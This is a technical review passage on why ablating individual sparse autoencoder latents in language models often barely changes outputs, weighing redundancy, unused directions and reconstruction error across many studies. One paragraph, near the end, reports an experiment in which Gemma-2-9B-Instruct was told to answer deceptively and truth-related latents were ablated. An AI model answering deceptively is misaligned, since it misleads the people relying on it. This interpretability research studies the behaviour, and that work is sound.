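For the direction head, the joint ablations are evidence against redundancy. If latents in the clean family compensated for one another, removing all 194 should have had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing all 194 had almost no effect, although replacing the whole vector with its average changed the predicted direction by 56°. The angular errors are signed averages, so increases and decreases could cancel, but the paper also reports that the predicted direction stayed essentially unchanged.

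In most language-model experiments, the model could still get the removed latents' information from other tokens or from the reconstruction error. Here the direction head can't use other tokens, because its only input is the edited vector. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also ran the head on the reconstruction alone, which excludes the reconstruction error as a source. Either latents outside the family supply the same information, or the head makes little use of how bright and clean an event is.

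When the tests were repeated in four dictionaries trained from different seeds, removing the clean family had no effect on the direction head in three of them but changed the output by about 10° in the fourth. The family in the fourth happened to include a latent that supports the reconstruction as a whole. In the main dictionary, zeroing the corresponding latent alone raised the angular error by 11° to 15°. One latent with a large effect can therefore make an otherwise inert family look important, and ablating the family jointly can't show which latent is responsible.

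The uncertainty head does use the clean family, and its results show that a large group of latents can matter even when most of its members seem not to. Removing the five frequent latents changed the predicted log error by 0.37, and removing the whole family changed it by 0.78. If the contributions add, the other 189 latents account for 0.41, or about 0.002 each. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues called a latent causal only if the change was at least 0.02, about nine times the average for these 189.

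These latents aren't necessarily copies of each other. Each is active on fewer than 5% of events, so dividing the work among them could be enough to make their average effects tiny. To check for overlap, one would compare the joint effect on each event with the sum of the separate effects of the latents active on that event. The paper gives separate effects for only a few named latents.

How much of a concept one latent represents can also depend on the training seed. In the main dictionary, removing the main auxiliary latent had about 70% of the effect of removing its whole family. In two other dictionaries, removing the closest equivalent changed the predicted log error by only 0.011 and 0.015, while removing the whole family changed it by 0.085 to 0.093. The fourth dictionary had no equivalent latent. So the near-null result for a single latent was partly due to chance in training, while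 the result for the family was stable.

### Latents that are active together

The best candidates for sharing a removed latent's work are latents active on the same tokens. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, selected such latents from three dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used four tasks that the model has to work out from examples in the prompt: copying a word from an earlier sequence, finding a label, applying a made-up rule and translating a word. They kept latents that were active at the last token on at least 90% of all prompts and met a similar requirement within groups of related prompts. This left 4 to 78 latents for each task and dictionary.

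They then zeroed all the latents in each set at once at the last token, kept the reconstruction error, and measured accuracy on prompts that the model had originally answered correctly. As controls, they removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the latents activate. Accuracy fell further for the selected set in all 12 combinations of task and dictionary. In the label task, removing nine latents from the TopK dictionary reduced accuracy to 18.4%, compared with an average of 93.6% for the random sets. The effect was weakest for copying with the ReLU dictionary, where accuracy was 95.7% after removing five latents, compared with 98.3% for the random sets.

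By construction, at least eight of the nine label latents are active on an average prompt, so splitting can't describe how they divide the work. The result doesn't show that they share the work, though. Hoang and colleagues removed latents one at a time only to study which logits changed, and they don't report accuracy after single ablations. One of the nine might account for most of the fall in accuracy. Or each might contribute a little to the correct answer's lead, in which case accuracy would collapse only once their combined loss exceeded that lead. Hoang and colleagues state that the result doesn't mean that every selected latent is necessary.

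Their single ablations do show how researchers can miss an effect. Ablating the selected latent shifted the logits in a consistent direction across prompts in only three of 239 selections, which spanned tasks and dictionaries. That makes sense for a latent involved in copying, which would support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Researchers who tracked one fixed word, or averaged signed logit changes over prompts, could find almost no effect. Tracking the correct answer in each prompt avoids this problem, and would also suit a comparison of single and joint ablations in these sets.

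### Latents with near-duplicates have larger effects

In a Gemma Scope dictionary, latents with closer neighbors tended to have larger ablation effects. The cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbor had a rank correlation of +0.220 with the latent's ablation effect (p = 0.0006). If sharing explained most weak effects, latents with close copies should instead be among the weakest. As Noël reasoned, splitting produces decoder directions with high cosines, and removing one member of such a pair should leave the concept partly in place.

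Noël found no clear relationship in two other dictionaries, where the correlations were +0.078 and +0.060. Noël attributes this to those dictionaries having fewer similar pairs, but the difference in correlation may be noise. The p-value implies a sample of about 240 latents, and if all three samples were that size, the difference between 0.220 and 0.078 wouldn't be statistically significant.

The positive correlation is evidence against the simplest version of the redundancy explanation, but not strong evidence against sharing in general. The median nearest-neighbor cosine in the Gemma Scope dictionary was only 0.272. At that cosine, two directions share about 7% of their squared length, so most of the latents compared have no near-duplicate. Noël also measured how similar the directions are, not whether the latents are active together. If similar latents divide the inputs between them,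 each keeps its full effect on the tokens where it is most active, which is where Noël measured it.

Differences in activation size may raise the correlation. Dictionaries may place more latents where the residual stream varies a lot, and latents there may have larger activations, so removing one makes a longer edit. Even if sharing work with neighbors weakens these latents, their effects could still be larger than average. Comparing latents with equal edit lengths, and counting only neighbors active on the same token, would test this. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, so near-duplicates explain little about which latents are weak.

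### Removing the lowest-ranked latents together

Another approach starts from the weak latents and removes many of them at once. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE, which ranks latents by the slope-based estimate of how much ablating each one alone would change the answer. They gave Gemma 2 9B Instruct questions about short passages, kept only those it answered correctly, and zeroed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked latents at every token.

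Removing the highest-ranked latent reduced the share of exactly correct answers from 100% to 80.5%. Removing the top 51 or so, half the number active on the last token, reduced it to 30.6%, while removing the same number from the bottom of the ranking reduced it only to 98.2%. With credit for partly correct answers, the score after removing the bottom set was 99.7%. Results were similar at two later layers and in a Llama 3 model.

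Removing those low-ranked latents together should have done visible damage if many of them had been backups for one another. But the set is smaller than "the bottom half" suggests. Shu and colleagues chose the 51 latents from all those with a positive estimated influence anywhere in the prompt. The passages average over 120 words, so there were probably far more than 51 latents to choose from, and the bottom 51 would be the extreme low end. The lowest-ranked sets for different questions about the same passage overlapped by only 0.15%, which is consistent with a very large pool of latents with negligible influence.

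The ranking also limits what the experiment can show about sharing. Latents that share an important concept each keep part of its slope, so they would tend to rank well above the bottom. A pair of true backups would rank low, because removing either one changes nothing and both slopes are close to zero. The result is therefore evidence mainly against backups within the lowest-ranked set, and only against ones important enough to change an answer.

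Removing only the low-ranked latents doesn't rule out that some of them do the same work as latents outside that set. If the high-ranked latents already supply everything required for the answer, removing their weaker substitutes would change nothing. One could test this by first removing just enough high-ranked latents to make the answers less certain, then removing the low-ranked ones. If the low-ranked latents are substitutes, removing them should now lower the correct answer's logit much more than it did while the high-ranked latents were in place.

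## Do some latents describe the input without being used by the model?

Ablating a latent may also change little because the rest of the model doesn't use what the latent represents. Text is sparse in the sense that most words, topics and formats are absent from most passages. The residual stream has this sparse structure too, because it starts as the embedding of the current token. The standard training objective rewards a dictionary for encoding that structure even if no later layer uses it.

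Even a well-trained model can carry information that its later layers don't use. Layers add to the residual stream, and nothing forces them to erase information that is no longer needed. For example, a word's spelling might matter in layer 3 and still be present in layer 20. If no later layer uses it, ablating a spelling latent at layer 20 would do nothing, even though the model used the spelling earlier. In an ablation experiment, "unused" can therefore only mean that no layer after the edit reads the latent's direction, at that token or a later one.

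### A direction that no later layer reads

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, x and y. On 10% of tokens, x is 1 because the sentence contains a negation. On a different 10%, y is 3 because the text is a recipe. Both coordinates are 0 everywhere else. The later layers choose between two next tokens and set the difference between their logits to 2x, so y does not affect the output.

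If a dictionary is trained to minimize the squared error plus 2 times the sum of the activations, the best activation for a coordinate with value v is v − 1, or zero if v is 1 or less. The larger coordinate, recipe, therefore gets a latent with an activation of 2, and negation gets no latent. Ablating the recipe latent changes the vector by 2 units but doesn't change the output. Removing the negation coordinate, x, from the vector would lower one token's probability from 0.88 to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.33 nats, but x is entirely in the reconstruction error.

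In a real model, ablating a latent that later layers don't use will probably still have a tiny effect. Each transformer layer rescales the residual stream vector by its overall size before using it, so removing any part of the vector slightly enlarges the rest. If a latent contributes a vector a tenth as long as h and at right angles to the rest of h, removing it enlarges the rest by 0.5%, which would change a logit lead of 5 by about 0.025.

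### Readable latents in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether a latent with a clear meaning must reflect something the model learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version had the weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. As a control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

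A language model wrote a description of each latent from texts that activate it, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate the latent. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, however, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones. The random transformers had latents for "papers", "trainers" and "Stark", among others.

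Heap and colleagues use a simple model to show how such structure can survive random weights. Suppose a vector is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of feature values that are mostly zero, D holds the features' directions and ε is noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse list z unchanged. A dictionary trained on Wx can therefore recover features of the text even if W is random. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in toy experiments a small random network with a nonlinear step also preserved the sparse structure and may have strengthened it.

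So a latent can be readable without reflecting any learned computation. This doesn't show that readable latents in trained models are unused. The experiment didn't ablate single latents, and doing so in a random transformer would reveal little about whether a latent is useful. Its later weights weren't trained to favor any direction, so removing the "papers" latent would probably change the output about as much as removing any other vector of that length, even though the model does nothing useful with either.

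In the same experiments, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. The spread grew with depth in trained models, as one would expect if later latents track more abstract properties, but stayed low in random models because most of their latents responded to only one token or a few. Only trained models had latents that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Latents for a single token are therefore the most likely to describe only the input, but some of them do affect the output. When Cho and colleagues ablated latents tied to one word, that word's logit usually fell, though often by very little.

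### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

If standard dictionaries use some latents to represent variation that the model ignores, a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output should need fewer latents. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, using GPT-2 small and ReLU dictionaries that each started with 46,080 latents. They froze the model, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction, and trained the dictionary to minimize the KL divergence between the model's outputs before and after the replacement, plus a sparsity penalty.

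A dictionary trained this way could match the output by using a later layer in a way the original model never does. To discourage this, a second version was also trained to reproduce the model's activations at all later layers. The table compares three dictionaries at layer 6 that raise the model's loss by similar amounts.

| Trained to match | Active latents per token | Live latents | Rise in loss (nats) |
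|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The standard dictionary needed about twice as many active latents per token to preserve the model's predictions equally well. Results at layers 2 and 10 were similar, and neither a larger dictionary nor more training data closed the gap. Braun and colleagues conclude that standard dictionaries capture structure in the dataset that is not the most useful for explaining what the network computes.

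The dictionary trained only on the output did take unusual routes. It reproduced later activations poorly, and training it from another seed gave quite different latents. Its latents can't be a list of what the model uses, since different sets of latents produce the same output. The version trained to match later activations as well was much more consistent across seeds, so it is the better comparison.

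That comparison doesn't show that half of the standard latents are unused. Some of the extra live latents come from feature splitting. In one region, the standard dictionary had separate latents for "by" in phrases like "led by" and "stop by", while the output-trained dictionary had latents for "by" or "from" in many contexts. Ablating a "led by" latent could still have a large effect, because on that phrase it may carry all the information about "by" that the model uses. Splitting doesn't explain why the standard dictionary also has more latents active on the same token. Some of these extra active latents may be unused, or many may each supply a small part of what the model uses. Braun and colleagues didn't ablate latents one at a time, so their results can't distinguish these possibilities.

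Braun and colleagues found one direction that has little effect on the model's output. It is the direction along which the residual stream before layer 10 varies most, and it nearly matches the direction of the massive activations at the first token. When they replaced the component along this direction at every later token with the component from a different text, the KL divergence was only 0.01 nats, the lowest for any of the 30 directions along which the activations vary most. The standard dictionary reproduced this component faithfully. It had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from the direction, compared with 2 in the dictionary trained on the output and later activations.

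This is close to the two-coordinate example, but those 593 latents aren't necessarily inert. Each points partly along the ignored direction and partly away from it, so ablating one also removes whatever else it contributes. Delisle and Tan found that many of the strongest latents in GPT-2 help to reproduce such a direction, and that their effects come from the parts that point elsewhere. A latent that helps describe something the model ignores can therefore have a large ablation effect as well as a small one.

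### Latents that match the input and latents that promote an output

Another approach is to examine how each latent's direction affects the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They applied the logit lens to each latent's decoder direction and kept the 20 tokens it would promote most. The input score is the fraction of the latent's top-activating tokens that are among these 20.

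To compute the output score, they ran the model on the prompt "In my experience," and increased the latent's activation by 10 times the largest activation of any latent. They then took the probability of the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens after this edit, weighted it slightly by rank, and subtracted the same quantity for the unedited model. A score of 0.01 roughly means that the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens reached a probability of 1%.

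Latents in early layers had high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third of the layers, the pattern reversed. A threshold of 0.01 on the output score excluded about 60% of the latents, but this score is not enough to conclude that those latents describe the input without affecting the output.

Later layers can use a latent even when its output score is low. In one example from Arad and colleagues, a layer 8 latent is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". Later layers clearly use this latent, but it scores near zero because "school" is not among the tokens its direction promotes. Many early latents may work this way, carrying information about the current word to later layers, and Cho and colleagues found that early ablations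 disturb the layers that follow. Latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures, which could mean that they feed intermediate steps or that nothing uses them.

The score also measures the effect of amplifying a latent, while ablation removes its normal contribution. An amplified latent may be far more active than it ever is on real text, so a high output score doesn't guarantee a measurable ablation effect. Ablation could also have an effect when the score is low, because the test uses a single prompt and only measures increases in the probability of 20 tokens. A latent that mainly makes certain words less likely could score zero and still affect the output wherever it is normally active.

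Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, selected latents in a similar way and then actually ablated them. They used only the weights to find latents that promote a coherent set of tokens. Each latent had to meet three criteria: its top ten tokens were spelled alike, those tokens had similar embeddings, and its logits were concentrated on a few tokens. They ablated up to 100 such latents in each of eight layers of Gemma-2-9B and eight of Llama-3.1-8B, at the token where each latent was most active. They paired each one with a latent that failed all three criteria, was active on the same token and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length.

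Across the 16 layers, the median KL divergence ranged from 0.016 to 0.38 nats for the selected latents and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for their partners. The selected latent also had the larger effect on its own top token in 88% to 100% of pairs.

Liu and Deng describe the partner's contribution as similar in size to the selected latent's, but they matched the two only on the length of the decoder direction, not on activation. Gemma Scope's decoder directions all have length one, so this matching does not narrow the choice of partner there. Liu and Deng tested each selected latent on the token where its activation was highest, while its partner only had to be active on that token.

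KL grows with the square of the edit's length, so activation differences alone would have to be roughly 4-fold to 28-fold, depending on the layer, to produce the observed gaps. Noël found a fourfold difference in median edit length between rare and frequent latents, so the low end is easy to believe. The high end is harder to explain without a difference in sensitivity. Recording each partner's activation and dividing KL by the squared length of the edit would settle whether sensitivity differs too.

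Rounding may also affect the weakest results. For all eight Gemma layers, the median change in the target's logit after ablating a partner is a multiple of 1/128, to the reported precision. This suggests the model computed its logits in a 16-bit format. These medians range from 0.016 to 0.047, so they could be only a few rounding steps, and the corresponding KL values might not be distinguishable from zero.

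Weak partners may still have effects that this test misses. Liu and Deng cut each prompt off at the ablated token, so they couldn't see effects on later tokens. In a separate experiment, they looked for latents whose directions should steer attention in the next layer. Ablating such a latent changed the target head's attention at that token by a median KL of 0.010 to 0.246, compared with at most 0.0017 for control latents. About 54% of the latents in Gemma-2-9B and 10% of those in Llama-3.1-8B met the criterion for steering attention from the current token. Liu and Deng measured only the target head's attention in these ablations, so the results show that the next layer responds to these latents, but not whether this affects the model's prediction.

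### Comparisons with random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the dictionary instead of the model. They trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with some parts held at random values. In one version, they froze the decoder directions. In another, they froze the encoder, so random weights largely determined which texts activated each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

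The soft-frozen dictionary did nearly as well as a normally trained one on standard tests. It scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the normal dictionary, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 on finding single latents that identify a concept. On editing facts, it scored 0.73 compared with 0.72. In that test, researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

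These results are weaker evidence about unused latents than they first appear. The editing test uses a trained mask to choose a set of latents to swap, so it can succeed even if no single latent matters much. Soft-frozen directions also aren't fully random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space, such as Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.02. With fully fixed random decoders, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a critique of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

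Their experiment on artificial data is more relevant to what the reconstruction objective rewards. They generated vectors from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of dictionary on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all among the most frequent. The fourth, a TopK dictionary, recovered 43%. A latent that matches no real feature can still help with reconstruction, and we have no particular reason to expect a model to use such a latent's direction as a unit.

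Noël's comparisons with random dictionaries do use single-latent ablations. Besides the 2.27-fold advantage of Gemma Scope latents described earlier, Noël found that ablating latents from a dictionary trained for the study produced 2.10 times as much KL per unit of edit length as ablating latents from an untrained one (95% interval 1.84 to 2.42). If the typical latent described variation that later layers ignore, ablating it should have had less effect than ablating a random direction. This is fairly good evidence that later layers use the typical latent, but it provides little evidence about the weakest ones.

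The random directions may be too weak a baseline, however, because they are spread evenly over the whole vector space, including parts where the model's activations hardly vary. If the model is generally more sensitive where its activations do vary, any dictionary that follows those activations would outperform the random directions. A better control would draw random directions with the same pattern of variation as the activations.

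The advantage of Noël's trained dictionary shrank to 1.19 (interval 1.02 to 1.39) when compared with a soft-frozen dictionary. Noël attributes most of the advantage over an untrained dictionary to the encoder, which determines when each latent is active. But the soft-frozen directions were also partly learned, so this comparison doesn't cleanly separate the encoder's contribution from the decoder's.

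Noël also compared the normal and soft-frozen dictionaries at four points during training. Between 3 million and 12 million tokens, the normal dictionary's lead in explained variance grew from zero to 0.077. Its lead in ablation effect showed no clear trend, with ratios of 1.09, 1.10, 1.39 and 1.26. We would expect this pattern if the normal dictionary was learning to describe variation that the model doesn't use. But with 120 latents at each point, Noël could easily have missed a moderate trend.

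### Can any test show that a latent is unused?

The main objection to the input-statistics explanation is that no finite set of ablations can prove that the model never uses a latent. The latent might matter only on rare inputs or on tasks the researchers didn't try. If ablating a latent has an effect on one in 1,000 of the tokens where it is active, researchers need to test about 3,000 active tokens to have a 95% chance of seeing the effect at least once. If the latent is active on one token in 1,900, finding that many active tokens takes about 5.7 million tokens of text, and the text must include the relevant kind of input.

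In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) conclude that dense latents, which are active on a large share of tokens, serve functional roles in the model. Many researchers had suspected that these latents were artifacts of training, and were too quick to dismiss them. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense latents often come in pairs pointing in opposite directions, which together reconstruct one direction in the residual stream. When they removed the space spanned by the dense latents and trained new dictionaries, far fewer dense latents appeared. The retraining result by itself only shows that the dense directions belong to the model's activations, which would also be true of a direction that no later layer uses. Dense latents in the last layers carry signals related to the output, which is better evidence that they have a function.

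I think this reply defeats a strong claim and leaves a weaker one standing.

This reply rules out calling a latent useless, but it doesn't explain why ablating the latent barely changes the output on ordinary text. Even if the latent matters in rare cases, later layers may not use it when it is active on ordinary text. Researchers can support this narrower claim if they state what kind of text they tested and how large an effect they could have missed.

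Better evidence would come from editing everything along the latent's direction d, not only the latent's own contribution. Let c be the component of h along d, whatever supplies it, and let c′ be the same component at a token from another text. The resampling edit that Braun and colleagues used replaces one with the other:

h → h + (c′ − c)d

This also replaces whatever other latents and the reconstruction error contribute along d. If the output still barely changes, those contributions can't be the reason the latent's effect is so small. If the output changes a lot, the model does use the direction, and ablating the latent removed too little of it. The test can't rule out copies of the same concept in other directions.

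Checking the weights doesn't depend on the choice of text. Later layers read the residual stream only through certain matrices, such as those that compute attention queries, keys and values. If d has almost no effect through any of these matrices or the final one, it won't matter for any input, apart from the slight rescaling described above. In practice the effects will be small instead of zero, so researchers would need to compare them with those of random directions. Liu and Deng's calculations cover only the final matrix and the next layer's queries and keys, so most of the matrices remain unchecked.

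If a standard latent describes only the input, a dictionary trained on the output and later activations probably won't include it. Standard latents without a close match in such a dictionary should therefore have smaller ablation effects than those with one, when the ablation edits are equal in length.

Finally, researchers can push the vector further in the direction of the ablation. If removing the latent barely changes the output but a somewhat larger edit changes it sharply, the later layers use that direction, and the small effect of ablation must have another cause.

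## Does the reconstruction error keep part of what was removed?

Ablating a latent can also barely change the output even when later layers use its direction, because the ablation removes too little. The error-preserving procedure subtracts only a·d, the latent's activation times its decoder direction. If the encoder underestimated how strongly the concept was present, the rest stays in the model as part of the reconstruction error e. Setting a latent to zero removes only what its decoder writes, as Liu and Deng point out, so it doesn't test how well the encoder read the input.

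Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 10 along d, but the latent has an activation of 8. Ablating the latent removes 80% of the vector. KL divergence grows with the square of the edit, so the ablation has 64% of the effect of removing the whole vector. For KL to fall to 1% of its full value, the activation would have to be only 1.

It would take errors of that size to produce the gaps in Noël's Gemma Scope dictionaries, where the strongest latent had 33 to 464 times the effect of the median one. If all concepts mattered equally and the strongest latent captured its concept completely, the median latent could be capturing only 5% to 17% of its own. Underestimating every concept by the same fraction wouldn't create these gaps, because it would shrink all the effects by the same factor.

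### An L1 penalty subtracts a constant

The best-known cause of underestimation is shrinkage under an L1 penalty. Take one latent and hold the others fixed. As its activation increases, the squared error changes at a rate of −2e·d, where e·d is the component of the error along d, and a penalty of c per unit of activation adds c to that rate. At the best activation the two cancel, so

e·d = c/2

The latent leaves c/2 in the reconstruction error along its own direction, however strong the concept is. If training averages the squared error over n coordinates, this remainder becomes cn/2. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) credits that form to Wright and Sharkey, and corrects for the shrinkage by retraining the decoder and a scaling factor for the activations without the penalty.

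A constant loss hurts weak activations most. With a leftover of 2, ablation gives these results:

| True strength | Reported activation | Share removed | Share of the full KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 3 | 60% | 36% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 11% |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | 9% | 0.8% |

Shrinkage can therefore make ablating a latent have almost no effect at tokens where the latent is barely active. But even removing the whole concept at strength 2.2 would have only about 5% of the effect it has at strength 10, so the missing effect was small. Noël measured each latent where it is most active, which is where shrinkage by a constant amount matters least, and Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries don't use an L1 penalty.

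Bal measured shrinkage in the toy model with 32 features by refitting the active latents' values on 5,000 held-out vectors, as Gao and colleagues had done. In the L1 dictionary, refitting raised the activations by 22.5% on average and reduced the squared error by 91.2%. In a TopK dictionary of similar sparsity, it lowered the activations by 0.05% on average. Ablating a latent with the L1 dictionary's average shrinkage still removes 82% of its concept and produces 67% of the KL divergence that removing the whole concept would.

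Refitting still cut the TopK dictionary's squared error by 64.8%, which means many individual activations were wrong, some too low and others too high. Ablating a latent whose activation is too high subtracts too much, which can overstate its effect. Errors in both directions add noise to a ranking of latents but don't push most effects toward zero.

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out that an imperfect reconstruction should be shorter than the original vector h even without shrinkage. If the reconstruction's cosine with h is κ, its squared error is smallest when it is κ times as long as h, and that error is 1 − κ² of h's squared length. Gemma Scope's reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original vectors in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), but this does not necessarily mean that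 Gemma Scope has shrinkage.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.89 and a normalized squared error of 0.21 for reconstructions from a Gemma Scope dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. At that cosine, the lowest error that rescaling could achieve is 1 − 0.89², which is also about 0.21. Making the reconstructions longer would therefore gain almost nothing, and they should be about 11% shorter than the originals. This calculation treats averages over many tokens as if they came from one token, and it doesn't measure shrinkage in individual latents, but it suggests that the dictionary has little general shrinkage beyond that 11%.

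### Concepts below the cutoff

TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries lose information differently, by setting activations below a cutoff to zero. If a latent's threshold is 4 and the encoder computes 3, the activation is zero, and whatever the other latents don't reconstruct goes into the error. Ablating the latent at that token removes nothing, as with the silent latents that Bal found. Where the latent is active, the cutoff leaves its activation unchanged, so the cutoff can't explain a weak effect at those tokens.

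Activation thresholds can still make joint ablations look weak. Suppose three latents would contribute 5, 3 and 3 units to the same logit shift, but the last two fall below their thresholds, so their contributions end up in the reconstruction error. Ablating every active latent for the concept then removes only 5 of the 11 units and gives about 21% of the KL that removing all 11 would give. A researcher would find no other active latent that accounts for the rest.

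### What the dictionary never learned

Some of the error comes from structure that has no latent. Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts the error e from h in dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the error's variance, depending on the dictionary. Its predictions had a cosine of only about 0.5 with h, whereas they would have pointed almost exactly along h if the map had only been correcting for shrinkage.

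In the middle layers, this predictable part got smaller as dictionaries got larger, while the rest stayed roughly constant at a fixed L0. Engels and colleagues infer that the predictable part contains features that larger dictionaries learn. They also trained new dictionaries on the two parts of one dictionary's error, and these explained about 46% of the variance in the predictable part and 41% in the rest. So both parts have structure that a dictionary can describe, though this alone doesn't show that the model uses it.

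Error unrelated to a latent hardly affects its ablation. At a squared error of 0.21, e is 0.46 times as long as h. Gemma-2-9B's residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, so an unrelated error typically has a component along d of 0.46/√3584, or about 0.008 of h's length. If 60 active latents contribute equally at right angles, each contributes about 0.115 of h's length, so the error adds or cancels about 7% of what ablation removes. The error can hide a large effect only if it contains the same concept, along d or in another direction.

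Noël found that at the first token of a text, a Gemma Scope reconstruction had a cosine of only 0.44 with the original vector, compared with about 0.93 at other positions. At least 81% of the original vector's squared length at the first token is therefore in the error, so a near-null ablation effect there is very weak evidence about what the model uses.

### How much the model relies on the error

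The error as a whole affects later layers. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Wes Gurnee that replacing activations with their reconstructions raises the loss more than random changes of the same length do. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, the KL divergence from the original output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as with random changes. Later work found that this gap disappears when the random changes are replaced with differences between real activations, so the error may be no more damaging than other realistic changes of its size.

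Engels and colleagues also added the two parts of the error back to the reconstruction, one at a time, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Each part recovered a share of the lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so leaving out either one would hurt the model's performance.

Marks and colleagues included the reconstruction error when they traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. They treated each latent as a node, and also the whole error vector of each component at each token. They estimated every node's effect on the choice of verb and kept the nodes whose effect was above a threshold. Removing all the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP layers did less damage. Better sparse autoencoders tended to leave a smaller share of the total effect in error nodes.

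In the same experiments, though, ablating a few of the selected nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every reconstruction error left in place. These dictionaries used an L1 penalty, so some shrinkage was likely. If the errors had held enough information about whether the subject was singular or plural, the model should still have chosen the right verb form.

Tiwari and colleagues found something similar in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told it to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and ablated latents that both aligned with a truth probe and had a steep slope for the answer. Ablating 16 of these latents flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%, compared with 1% for random latents. The procedure kept the reconstruction error and removed 5.7% of the residual stream's length on average. If that figure is the length of the edit,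 the error was about eight times as long.

Both studies removed groups of latents chosen for their large estimated effects. Their results are good evidence that leaving the reconstruction error in doesn't generally prevent an ablation from changing the model's outputs, but weaker evidence about latents with near-null effects, since those may be the latents whose concepts the encoder captures badly.

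### Projecting out the whole direction

To check a particular latent, researchers can compare its ablation with a larger edit. Like the resampling edit described earlier, it acts on everything along d, but it removes that component instead of replacing it:

h → h − (h·d)d

If d has length one, the amount this removes is

h·d = a + (overlap with other latents) + b·d + e·d

where b is the decoder's bias, and the overlap is the sum of the other latents' activations, each multiplied by the cosine between that latent's direction and d. Researchers can compute all four terms before running any later layers. If e·d is small compared with a, the error can't be hiding much along this direction.

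The drawback of projection is that it also removes the overlap term, which comes from other latents that may represent different concepts. Suppose a latent has an activation a of 4 and the error e adds 1 unit along d. A neighbor with an activation of 10 and a cosine of 0.272, the median nearest-neighbor cosine in one of Noël's dictionaries, adds another 2.7. If the bias adds nothing and the edits are small, projection gives about 3.7 times the KL of the ablation. Removing only a and e·d gives 1.56 times the KL, so most of the increase comes from the neighbor. Running this intermediate edit as well helps avoid attributing another latent's effect to the error.

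A null result from projection also needs checking, because the edit may not have removed the information. A probe trained on the edited vectors can detect this. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), projecting out one direction left the information fully decodable from the rest of the residual-stream vector, although replacing the whole vector flipped every answer. The paper therefore draws no causal conclusion from the failed projection.

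### Ablating with and without the error

Another test repeats the ablation after dropping the reconstruction error e from both the ablated and unablated runs. The ablation makes the same edit with or without e, so a much larger effect without e suggests that e was supplying the same information as the latent.

This test can miss a large leftover. If the later layers responded linearly, subtracting a·d would shift each logit by the same amount with or without e, even if e contained half of the concept. Including e changes the effect of the ablation only if the response is nonlinear, for example because the later layers can use either the latent or the error and don't need both. Dropping the error is better than projection at finding such backups, but worse at finding leftovers that add to the latent's contribution.

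Dropping e also changes the model's output distribution before the latent is ablated. If it lowers the probability of the top token from 0.99 to 0.90 in a choice between two tokens, the same small logit shift produces about nine times as much KL. Researchers should therefore compare logit shifts as well as KL, and repeat the test on unrelated latents whose ablation edits have the same norm. If dropping e increases the effects of those latents by as much, the changed starting distribution is the likely cause.

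Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that keeping the reconstruction error isolates the change the researcher made but doesn't guarantee that the edited vector resembles anything the model normally produces.

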